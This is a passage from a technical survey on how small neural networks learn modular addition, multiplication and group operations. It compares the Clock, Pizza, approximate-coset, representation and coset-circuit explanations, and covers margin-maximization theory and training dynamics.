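The Pizza formula describes the output of a whole layer. Replacing the ReLU with squaring makes the calculation exact, so it is easier to see how individual neurons produce that output. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives evidence that this replacement is harmless. After training the p = 23 network with ReLU, the researchers swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z|, z² and even z⁸, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with z or z³. ReLU(z) is half z plus half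 |z|, and these results suggest that the network's accuracy depends on the |z| half.

In that network, the input weights of each neuron follow a wave cos(wj + φ), where j runs over the numbers, w is short for w_k, and φ is the neuron's phase, meaning how far its wave is shifted. The output weights follow cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the phase. If the neuron squares its input, then for a and b it computes

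(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = (1 + cos(w(a − b))) × (1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ))

The square contains a wave in a + b, which the plain sum did not. Multiplying by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) gives one part that doesn't depend on φ and several that do. When the phases of the neurons are evenly spread around the circle, the parts that depend on φ cancel, and the average contribution of a neuron to the logit of c is

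½ (1 + cos(w(a − b))) × cos(w(a + b − c))

The doubled output phase is essential because it cancels the 2φ in the wave for a + b. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough to cancel the unwanted parts exactly.

The factor ½(1 + cos(w(a − b))) equals cos²(w(a − b)/2), the square of the Pizza factor, so opposite points are a problem here too. Multiplying out the average gives three waves:

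½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

This network uses every frequency, so the last step is to add these up over all (p − 1)/2 of them. If c = a + b, the first wave equals 1 at every frequency and the sum is large. Otherwise its values nearly cancel and add up to −½. The other two waves behave in the same way at c = 2a and c = 2b. The total is

logit(c) = −½ + p/4 (if c = a + b) + p/8 (if c = 2a) + p/8 (if c = 2b)

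For p = 23, a = 3 and b = 9, the correct answer 12 gets 5.25, the wrong answers 6 and 18 get 2.375 each, and every other answer gets −0.5. The two false peaks rise half as far above −0.5 as the true one. When a and b are equal, all three peaks fall on the correct answer.

The paper proves the same formula, multiplied by a constant that depends on the number and strength of the neurons, and calls the result a "flawed indicator function". An indicator function is 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else. Since the true peak is always higher, larger weights can bring the probability of the correct answer arbitrarily close to 1. The proof assumes squaring, equal strengths and the same number of neurons at every frequency. The 512-neuron network nearly met the last two conditions. However, the researchers trained it on the complete table, so this part of their work explains how a network computes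 the answers but not why it would generalise to unseen pairs.

Three years earlier, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gave weights for a squaring network that adds without false peaks. In that network, a and b have separate input weights, so each neuron has one phase for a, φ₁, and another for b, φ₂. Its output phase is φ₁ + φ₂. The wave in 2a − c then still contains φ₁ − φ₂, so it averages to zero over many neurons with random phases. Only the peak at a + b remains, and with the same number and strength of neurons, the margin is p/4 instead of p/8. The p = 23 network uses the same weights for a and b, so φ₁ and φ₂ are equal and the false peaks remain.

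Gromov also trained networks of this design, some of them by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The output phases were close to φ₁ + φ₂, and even closer with AdamW. Yip and colleagues object that he showed only that the weights are roughly single waves, which doesn't establish the algorithm. His phase measurements partly address this objection, because single waves with unrelated phases would not add numbers. Gromov reports that his formula also works with ReLU but needs more neurons to reach 100% accuracy.

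### A ReLU layer as an area under a curve

With ReLU, the output of one neuron no longer splits into a few neat waves. Yip and colleagues deal with this by treating all the neurons of one frequency together. Their main network had fixed attention, p = 59 and four key frequencies, and its output phases were again almost exactly twice the input phases. Leaving aside the Pizza factor, which is the same for all of these neurons, a neuron with phase φ contributes

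ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

Plotted against φ, this gives a curve whose area over one full turn is ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), the desired score. The sum over infinitely many neurons at evenly spaced phases would equal that area. A real network has a limited number of neurons at each frequency, so it estimates the area by adding up rectangles, a standard method called numerical integration. Each neuron acts like one rectangle. Its weights set the width, and the curve's value at its phase sets the height. In the main network, the estimate was wrong by 3% to 5% on average, depending on the frequency.

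The team also wanted to guarantee the layer's accuracy without running it on every input. Because the slope of the curve has a known limit, they could calculate an upper bound on the error from the positions and widths of the rectangles alone. The bound was 48% to 70%. Since this is below 100%, it is informative for every input, but it is more than ten times the actual error. The calculation ignores how rectangles that are too wide partly make up for neighbours that are too narrow.

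They repeated the analysis on networks trained from 151 random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In those 100, the integration error was below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies. So the explanation works for most of the networks, but about a third don't fit it cleanly.

One result seems to contradict the Pizza account. In the main network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. When the team kept only the |z| half of the ReLU, the order reversed, with 85% for Clock and 99% for Pizza. The difference comes from a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave passes through the other half of the ReLU, the linear half, and adds a multiple of

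−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the score from the accompanying pizza. It strengthens the signal for nearly opposite points and weakens it for points close together. If the correction is 0.42 times as strong as the main signal, the combined strength varies only between about 0.42 and 0.72 as a and b move apart, where the plain Pizza factor varies between 0 and 1. The Clock formula would then explain about 99% of the variance, close to the 98% that Yip and colleagues measured.

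A good fit to the Clock formula, including the 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues found in their original network, therefore doesn't show that a network uses the Clock algorithm. The correction seems to matter more here than in Zhong and colleagues' network, possibly because of weight decay. Zhong and colleagues used a decay strength of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01, which would prune the second wave much less.

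### One algorithm or several

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm. McCracken and colleagues disagree, arguing that the Clock and Pizza algorithms, along with the solutions of simpler networks, are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number.

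A wave can sort numbers in this way too. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on, which form an exact coset. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, six steps fall just short of a full cycle, and the wave has the values 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961 at 0, 6, 12 and 18. A neuron that responds to this wave therefore responds almost equally to these four numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

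In the earlier example with p = 13, frequency 1 gave its highest scores to 2, 3 and 4, and frequency 5 gave its highest to 3, 8 and 11. Only 3, the correct answer, is in both sets. On this account, every network that adds frequencies together narrows down the answer by intersecting approximate cosets, however it computes the waves.

If the frequencies come at random, their theorem says that m of them are enough when

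m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The margin then exceeds δm with probability at least ρ, where ρ and δ are chosen between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a modulus of 1,000 needs 6 frequencies and one of 1,000,000 needs 12.

The team offers two kinds of evidence besides the logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies. First, when they replaced neurons in trained networks with simple waves, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in a + b. Second, with a modulus of 66, networks of every type disproportionately learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. This supports the comparison with remainders, because the Clock and Pizza formulas don't obviously explain it.

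However, the coset description leaves out how high each wave is. A remainder after division by 6 rules out five sixths of the numbers below 66, but in the prime case the frequency-11 wave is positive at 33 of the 67 numbers, so it rules out only about half. A network therefore can't find the answer just by checking which sets a candidate belongs to. It has to add up scores that depend on the waves' heights.

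The theorem also uses pure Clock logits, without the Pizza factor, so it doesn't predict the poor performance on nearly opposite numbers that Zhong and colleagues saw when they isolated a circle. A single Pizza circle and a single Clock circle make different mistakes. This weakens McCracken and colleagues' comparison of the two algorithms to programs that carry out the same search with different data structures, since such programs give the same answers.

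The logarithmic count doesn't apply to the simpler networks that learn all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding an embedding or another layer to these networks changes this.

In a follow-up, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the algorithms also match at a more detailed level. They found the Pizza disc in a published Clock network, and they recorded which inputs most strongly activated each neuron in hundreds of trained networks. Whether attention was fixed or trainable, these inputs were mostly pairs in which a and b were close together, as happens when φ₁ and φ₂ are equal.

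Their other measurements give less support for a complete match. They compared the gradient symmetry of the two types of network, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The distance was 0.78, which they label a "very strong difference" in their table, although no single measurement separated every network of one type from every network of the other. They also found that with trainable attention, some neurons receive a wave in a + b before the ReLU. Attention evidently does a little of the multiplying, and they describe it as a weak non-linearity.

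Both teams found that when a network receives a and b side by side, through separate weights, its logits depend very little on the distance between a and b. These networks have no attention, yet they show the sign that Zhong and colleagues used to identify the Clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that φ₁ and φ₂ vary separately in these networks, as they do in Gromov's formula, where the average contribution of the neurons is exactly the Clock logit. Whether a and b share a phase thus seems to explain the shape of the logits better than whether attention is trainable.

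## Modular multiplication and other operations

The networks described so far all add. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if we rearrange the nonzero numbers around the ring, because multiplying by 5, for example, then moves every number the same distance. In the usual order, it moves each number a different distance.

### Multiplying by adding exponents

Take p = 7 and list the powers of 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 7:

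| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The next power, 3⁶, is 1 again, so the powers repeat in a cycle of six. Each cycle includes every number from 1 to 6 exactly once, which makes 3 a generator. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, which are also 4 and 5. The sum, 9, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6, and the number with exponent 3 is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 4 × 5 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

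Every prime has a generator. For p = 113, 3 works again, and the exponents form a ring of 112. The number 0 has no exponent, so a network has to learn separately that the 225 problems containing 0 have the answer 0.

A network with one-hot inputs needs no extra step to look up the exponents. Its embedding can place each number on a circle according to its exponent, and its output weights can convert the resulting exponent back to a number. For such a network, multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 113 is the same training problem as adding modulo 112 with the numbers renamed.

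In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much renaming matters by randomly renaming the inputs and answers of addition modulo 97 in ten ways. All 30 networks they trained on these versions memorised their training pairs and later generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 100%.

Unlike the ring for addition modulo 113, this ring has an even number of positions, 112, so each number has an exact opposite. Because 3⁵⁶ is 112, or −1, modulo 113, the opposite of x is 113 − x. A network that only averages points on circles couldn't distinguish 5 × 108 from 6 × 107 at any odd frequency, as on the 12-hour clock. Networks can still learn waves on an even ring. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on addition modulo 118, and waves at the key frequencies accounted for 94% to 99.8%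 of the variance in the input embeddings.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one-layer transformers trained on multiplication modulo 97, all frequencies were equally strong in the embedding, and cosines were stronger than sines. The paper applies the Fourier transform to the numbers in their usual order, so this result is compatible with a few key frequencies in the exponents, though it doesn't establish them. A cosine and sine of one frequency in the exponent, rearranged into the usual order, together have equal strength at all 48 ordinary frequencies. The special treatment of 0 may explain the stronger cosines, because a one-hot list for 0 contains every cosine equally and no sines.

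They also took a transformer trained on multiplication and retrained only its embedding and output matrix on addition. It generalised sooner than a network trained from scratch, and the same method worked from addition to multiplication. Keeping the multiplication embedding and retraining the rest on addition hindered learning. We would expect these results if the networks use the same procedure for both operations but embed the numbers differently. However, failures in this test are weaker evidence than successes, because a transformer trained on subtraction could not be reused even for subtraction.

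### Groups and representations

Addition modulo 6 and multiplication of the numbers 1 to 6 modulo 7 are the same group with different labels. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member must leave every other unchanged, each member must have an inverse that undoes it, and the result must not depend on where brackets are placed.

The 120 shuffles of five cards also form a group, called S₅, since one shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle. The order of the shuffles matters in this group. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the swaps in reverse order. No table of exponents can turn combining shuffles into addition, because a sum doesn't depend on the order.

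A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining the members they stand for. On a ring of numbers, each frequency k gives one:

```
ρ(x) =  | cos(w_k x)   −sin(w_k x) |
        | sin(w_k x)    cos(w_k x) |
```

This matrix rotates the plane by the angle w_k x. Multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) gives ρ(a + b), and equating the entries of the two sides gives the angle-sum identities for cosine and sine.

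The simplest useful representation of S₅ is the sign, a single number that is +1 if a shuffle consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices to describe where the five cards go. Four dimensions are enough because the destination of the last card follows from the others. Both representations are irreducible, which means we cannot split them into smaller ones. The irreducible representations on a ring are the waves. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, including a trivial one that assigns 1 to every shuffle.

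### An algorithm for any finite group

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine group members a and b in three steps:

1. Replace a and b with their matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For every candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix of c's inverse and add up the diagonal entries. This sum is the trace, and it serves as the score of c.

If c is the right answer, applying ab and then the inverse of c changes nothing, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), twice the Clock score, so the Clock algorithm is a special case of this method. A network can add up the scores from several representations, just as it can for several frequencies.

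The main evidence comes from a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on S₅. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and the other representations contributed nothing. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which is the 16 entries of the standard representation's matrix plus one for the sign. Of the neurons, 7 were devoted only to the sign representation, 119 only to the standard representation, and 2 were always off.

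To test whether the network relied on these matrices, Chughtai and colleagues removed the signal for ρ(ab) from the neurons. Removing the standard matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of uniform guessing, while removing the sign raised it only to 0.0009. Removing the signals for ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone made no difference. These tests show that the network needs ρ(ab), but not that it obtains ρ(ab) by multiplying matrices.

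The team repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four random seeds for each of two network types. They report that all the networks use the algorithm, but the evidence is uneven. For S₅, keeping only the terms the algorithm predicts lowered the average loss. For modular addition, doing so raised the transformers' average loss from 0.0000003 to 0.02 with modulus 113, and to 0.26 with modulus 118. The discarded terms therefore mattered in at least some of these networks.

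The networks also varied in which representations they used. Across 50 networks trained on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and none used the six-dimensional one. A second four-dimensional representation, the standard matrix multiplied by the sign, appeared less often than the standard one, even though it performs better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues could not explain this preference.

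### Following one card

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different explanation. They found neurons that check where individual cards go. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices.

In one example, a neuron helps determine whether shuffle b followed by shuffle a puts card 5 in place 1. Shuffle b moves card 5 to place m, and shuffle a then moves the card in place n to place 1, so card 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when m = n. The neuron receives 2m − 6 from b and 6 − 2n from a, so its total input is 2(m − n), which is zero when m = n.

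The ReLU passes this on only if m is greater than n. If m = 2 and n = 4, the input is −4 and the neuron outputs zero, even though the card has not reached place 1. A second neuron with the opposite signs covers these cases. Their outputs add up to 2|m − n|, which is zero only when card 5 arrives in place 1. Any activity therefore counts against the candidates that put card 5 there. With neurons for all 25 combinations of card and place, the activity counts against every wrong candidate but not the right one.

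The 24 shuffles that leave card 5 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside S₅. The 24 shuffles that move card 5 to place 1 form one of its cosets. The neuron receives the same input from every b in such a coset. These cosets are exact, whereas the waves on a prime ring form only approximate ones.

Stander and colleagues looked for this pattern in 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on shuffles of six cards. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (156 for five cards and 1,455 for six) for the one whose cosets best matched the neuron's input. More than 99.2% of neurons matched some subgroup at least partly. For the vast majority, variation within the cosets was less than a millionth of the total. In 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, removing the neurons that matched no subgroup did not change accuracy.

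Stander and colleagues also changed the networks in ways whose effects should be predictable. Reversing the signs of the inputs from both a and b left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to zero because matching places no longer cancelled. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what two partner neurons computed together, lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

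### Why both explanations fit

The standard representation shows why the same logits can support both accounts. In this representation, the trace of a shuffle's matrix is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. For ab followed by the inverse of c, the trace is therefore the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus 1. If c is the right answer, all five cards match and the trace is 4. If c is wrong, at most three cards match and the trace is at most 2, because if four cards matched, the fifth would have to match too.

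A network that counts matching cards therefore produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace. It is also hard to tell which method a network uses by removing parts of it. Whether card 5 is in place 1 (1 if it is, 0 if not) equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of the standard matrix, so removing the matrix removes the information about the cards too.

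Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that the neurons in these networks have both properties and that each account covered only part of the structure. They describe the standard representation with five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each card. The matrices rearrange these arrows exactly as the shuffles rearrange the cards. A neuron measures how far an arrow points along a fixed direction q, so each input can give it only five different values.

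The five arrows add up to zero, so the five values do too. In the example above, the values from a are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Adding 1 to each of these and subtracting 1 from each value from b would leave the neuron's total input unchanged, so the coset account does not explain why the values add up to zero. The matrix account requires them to add up to zero, but does not explain why there are only five.

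In Wu and colleagues' explanation, a complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of arrows u and v, and all of these neurons share the direction q. The score of a candidate c is

score(c) = −Σ (u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v) × ReLU(q · (u − v))

where the dots stand for the product that measures how closely two arrows align. If c = ab, the matrix in the middle changes nothing, and an arrow aligns fully only with itself. For those pairs u − v is zero, so the ReLU removes the penalty. If c is wrong, the matrix turns some arrows into others, and the network subtracts a full penalty for at least one of them.

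This explains the preference for the standard representation that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A circuit for that representation needs five vectors and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the version multiplied by the sign needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. From each network, they built an idealised copy that follows the explanation exactly. The formula above depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so checking one pair of shuffles covers all 14,400. They calculated how far the real network's logits could differ from the copy's. The real network must be right wherever the copy's margin exceeds that difference.

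The table gives the results for 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Method | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Proof from arrows | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Proof from cosets alone | 0% | not given |

The 50.4% average combines two very different groups of networks. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks in the second group didn't fit the explanation, for example because q differed between neurons or some pairs of arrows were missing. Yet all 100 networks had both properties the earlier teams had reported, so finding those properties isn't enough to explain a network.

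The 0% for cosets alone doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumed the worst about everything the account leaves open, perhaps unnecessarily. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction. Stander and colleagues' results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have shown it was wrong.

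### A proof for arbitrary groups

These studies examined networks that were already trained. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting and for any finite group, training from almost every random start leaves each neuron with a single non-trivial irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different).

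They also prove that the neuron uses only a small part of that representation. Describing a neuron's response to the standard representation of S₅ could take a 4 × 4 matrix of coefficients. After training, this matrix has rank one, so it is the product of two lists of four numbers. The lists for a, b and the answer must also be related, much as the output phase equals the sum of the input phases in modular addition. The weights in Wu and colleagues' circuits have exactly this form, with q as the list that a and b share. But the theorem doesn't require the lists to come from a set of arrows that the matrices exchange, so it explains the representations but not the cosets.

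The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU.
- Training uses the complete table, so the theorem says nothing about unseen pairs.
- Training moves in infinitely small steps and keeps the overall size of each neuron's weights fixed at first.
- The logits stay close to zero, which allows a simpler loss in which the neurons don't affect one another. He and colleagues prove that this loss gives nearly the same path as the real one for a limited time, but the theorem describes where the path ends.

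In a second stage, the sizes grow and the loss falls to zero, provided the right answer already has the highest logit. He and colleagues prove that this condition holds for very wide networks on Abelian groups, in which the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter. For other groups, they rely on experiments.

The theorem doesn't determine which representation a neuron learns. In experiments by He and colleagues on the shuffles of four cards, more neurons learned the larger representations, apparently because a random start contains more of them. This seems to conflict with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that none of their 50 networks used the largest representation of S₅. But the counts are hard to compare, because He and colleagues counted neurons in a very wide squaring network, while Chughtai and colleagues counted the representations that affected the output of a small ReLU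 network trained with weight decay.

### Which polynomials networks learn

Many formulas are addition or multiplication with relabeled inputs or outputs. For example, ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so a network can relabel a and b as a + 1 and b + 1, multiply, and subtract 1 from the product. For (a + b)², it can add a and b and then relabel the sum as its square. The embedding and output weights can do this relabeling, so such formulas shouldn't need a new procedure.

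Furuta and colleagues trained transformers on a range of polynomials modulo 97, using between 30% and 90% of the possible input pairs. The middle column of this table gives the smallest share of pairs that was enough for a network trained from scratch to generalise.

| Formula | Share needed | A simpler form |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b)², (a + b)³ | 30% | add, then rename the answer |
| a² − b² | 30% | rename both inputs, then add |
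| a² − b | 40% | rename both inputs, then add |
| 2a + b | 50% | rename a, then add |
| ab + b | 50% | rename a, then multiply by b |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | no single addition or multiplication |
| a³ + ab | 90% | no single addition or multiplication |
| a³ + ab² + b | none worked | no single addition or multiplication |

Power and colleagues' networks also failed to learn the last formula.

Furuta and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a polynomial factorises into sums or differences, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a² + ab + b² also factorises modulo 97, into (a − 35b)(a − 61b). Each factor mixes a and b, so a network that used this factorisation would have to add twice and then multiply. The easier formulas all need only one such step.

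Even among these, some need more data. In this design, a and b share one embedding, so renaming only a is harder than renaming both in the same way. With 2a + b, the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) also have different answers, so seeing one pair in training no longer gives the answer to the other.

A failure can also come from the network's design. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, studied networks that receive each number as a fixed point on a circle and raise weighted sums of the two points to a power k. With k = 2, squaring the sum produces only waves in 2a, a + b and 2b. In general, the network can compute ma + nb for small whole numbers m and n only if m + n = k. It cannot compute ab at all, because its fixed input code prevents it from rearranging the numbers by exponent.

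This rule correctly predicted the outcome of 99.8% of 585 training runs. Networks that could not express a formula failed even on their training pairs, however wide they were. An ordinary ReLU network memorised all the same tasks, and on harder ones such as ab it generalised thousands of steps later.

### Tables without a group

The length of an operation's formula doesn't reliably predict how hard the operation is for a network to learn. One of Gu and colleagues' renamed versions of addition modulo 97 has 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial, but networks learned the renamed tables as reliably as ordinary addition.

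For comparison, they built random tables of the same size, requiring only that each answer appear once in every row and column. Such a table is called a Latin square, and is like a completed sudoku without the boxes. Latin squares include every group's table, as well as tables that don't come from any group. The polynomials of the random tables were about as long as those of renamed addition.

All 24 networks trained on random tables fitted their training pairs, but their held-out accuracy stayed below 0.14%, compared with about 1% for guessing. A network can do worse than guessing because an answer that appears in the training pairs for a row or column is always wrong for a new pair in that row or column.

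Gu and colleagues also prove two results that hold for any fixed share of the table used in training. For Abelian groups, they show that among the ReLU networks that answer every training pair correctly by a set margin, even the least accurate of those with the smallest weights approaches 100% accuracy on the unseen pairs as the table grows. For Latin squares drawn uniformly at random, the chance that any learning method reaches a given accuracy from the training pairs alone shrinks towards zero as the table grows.

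The guarantee for Abelian groups applies only if training reaches one of these smallest-weight networks, and the experiments did not test whether it does. The negative result holds for every method that uses only the training pairs, so it does not depend on this condition.

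## Why training settles on waves

Gu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the networks that reach a set margin with the smallest weights. For modular addition, this leaves open why waves allow a network to reach a given margin with small weights, and whether gradient descent, starting from random weights, ever reaches such a network.

### The largest margin for the size of the weights

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, answered the first question for a simple network. It has one layer of neurons that square their input, with separate weights for a and b. A neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w adds this to the logit of c:

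(u(a) + v(b))² × w(c)

The margin of the whole network is its smallest margin on any of the p² problems. Doubling every weight multiplies all the logits by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks of the same size. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) measures size by taking the square root of the sum of each neuron's squared weights, cubing it, and adding up the cubes for all the neurons. The paper calls this the natural measure for neurons that square their input. Ordinary weight decay instead shrinks the plain sum of squared weights.

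The theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. For a network of size 1, the largest possible margin is

√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

Every network that reaches this margin has the following properties:

- In each neuron, u, v and w are pure waves of one shared frequency.
- The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, as in Gromov's formula.
- Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron.

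The first property follows from how a neuron contributes to the gap between the correct logit and the average wrong one. Averaged over all problems, its contribution is proportional to

Σ U_k V_k W_k cos(D_k)

where U_k, V_k and W_k are the strengths of the waves of frequency k in u, v and w. D_k is the phase error, meaning the difference between the output phase and the sum of the input phases. The size limit fixes the sum of the squares of all these strengths. Suppose a neuron with a single frequency contributes 1. If it divides the same size equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 of its former value and each product to 0.35, so the total is only 0.71. With n frequencies, the total is 1/√n.

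A stored table does badly by this measure. Morwani and colleagues show that squaring neurons can store any table with two neurons for each pair, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. If x is 1 for only one value of a and y is 1 for only one value of b, and both are otherwise 0, the result is non-zero for that pair alone. These neurons have one-hot weights, which for p = 71 spread their strength over all 35 frequencies. Even with the best balance between input and output weights, the table's margin is about a sixth of the best one. The table also needs 10,082 neurons, while 280 are enough for the waves.

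The team trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on the complete table for p = 71, with a small penalty on their measure of size. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly all its neurons became pure waves. They also trained a ReLU network with the ordinary sum-of-squares penalty. In its typical neuron, one frequency accounted for about 90% of the squared strength, so the theorem describes this network only approximately.

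### Every frequency or only a few

The third property seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used five of its 56 frequencies. The theorem requires all of them because the margin depends only on the highest-scoring wrong answer. If some wrong answers score higher than others, the network can increase the margin by evening out their scores.

In the earlier example with p = 13, if the frequencies share a total strength of 1 equally, frequency 1 alone gives a margin of 0.11, and frequencies 1 and 5 together give 0.66. All six give 1.08, and every wrong answer then has the same score. Under Morwani and colleagues' measure, moving strength from one frequency to another doesn't change the network's size, so the margin improves without the network getting larger. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the same effect for p = 23, in networks of 128 neurons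 whose weights the researchers set by hand. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 0.00000000000001 with all 11.

The transformer didn't use so few frequencies for lack of neurons, since it had 512 and the theorem requires only 448 when p = 113. The unusual measure of size doesn't seem to explain it either, because Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network, trained with the ordinary penalty, spread its neurons almost evenly over all the frequencies. That network had no separate embedding, which fits McCracken and colleagues' finding that adding a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number of frequencies.

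The theorem doesn't cover networks with an embedding, so it doesn't explain why they use fewer frequencies. They may do so because an embedding places two weight matrices one after the other. Weight decay on both matrices favours a product with few independent patterns, and each frequency needs two patterns, a cosine and a sine. Each extra frequency would then add to the weight-decay penalty. This remains a conjecture for modular addition.

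A similar mismatch occurs for the shuffles of five cards. Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least 1,190 squaring neurons, a network with the largest margin uses every irreducible representation except the trivial one, and that each neuron uses just one. Chughtai and colleagues' networks mostly used the sign and standard representations. They had 128 ReLU neurons and an embedding, so they are far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

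### From the best network to the trained one

Training might not find waves even though they are the best solution. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about the lowest point of the loss plus a penalty on the weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin at that point approaches the largest possible. But gradient descent doesn't always reach the lowest point. They also cite results about gradient descent itself, but these guarantee only that the weights approach a point where the slope conditions for a maximum hold, and the margin there may not be the largest.

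*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows the weights from the start of training. The network again squares its inputs, but a and b share their input weights. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. For each frequency, α is the strength of its wave in the input weights and β is its strength in the output weights. The phase error D is twice the input phase minus the output phase.

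The starting weights must be very small, so that all p answers have almost the same probability. In that state, lowering the loss is almost the same as raising the average margin, the quantity from Morwani and colleagues' proof. The waves then grow independently of one another, both within a neuron and between neurons:

rate of change of α = 2p × αβ × cos D

rate of change of β = p × α² × cos D

rate of change of D = −p × (4β − α²/β) × sin D

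When D is close to zero, its cosine is close to 1 and both strengths grow, faster as they get larger. If D is more than 90°, the cosine is negative and the strengths shrink at first. If α and β start out equal, D always moves towards zero under the third equation, and it moves faster as β grows. By the time β has doubled, the sine of D has fallen to a fourteenth of its starting value, so a phase error that started at 60° is now less than 4°.

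Small initial differences therefore become very large. The table shows the equations' results for four frequencies in one neuron. Each frequency starts with α equal to β, and the last column shows how much each β has grown by the time the first frequency's β has grown 100-fold.

| Starting strength | Starting phase error | Growth of β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100-fold |
| 1 | 60° | about 9-fold |
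| 1 | 120° | about 1.3-fold |
| 0.8 | 0° | about 4-fold |

The paper calls this the lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights decide which frequency will dominate each neuron. A frequency does best if it starts out strong and with a small phase error. Experiments show the effect of starting strength. The proof covers the case where all frequencies start equally strong, and shows that the one with the smallest phase error comes to dominate with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows.

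The proof also assumes that neurons square their inputs, that training uses the complete table, and that training steps are infinitely small. Squaring makes the mathematics easier, but in practice a few neurons that happen to start with small phase errors grow so much faster than the others that they dominate the output. The researchers say that adjusting the size of the training steps can reduce this problem.

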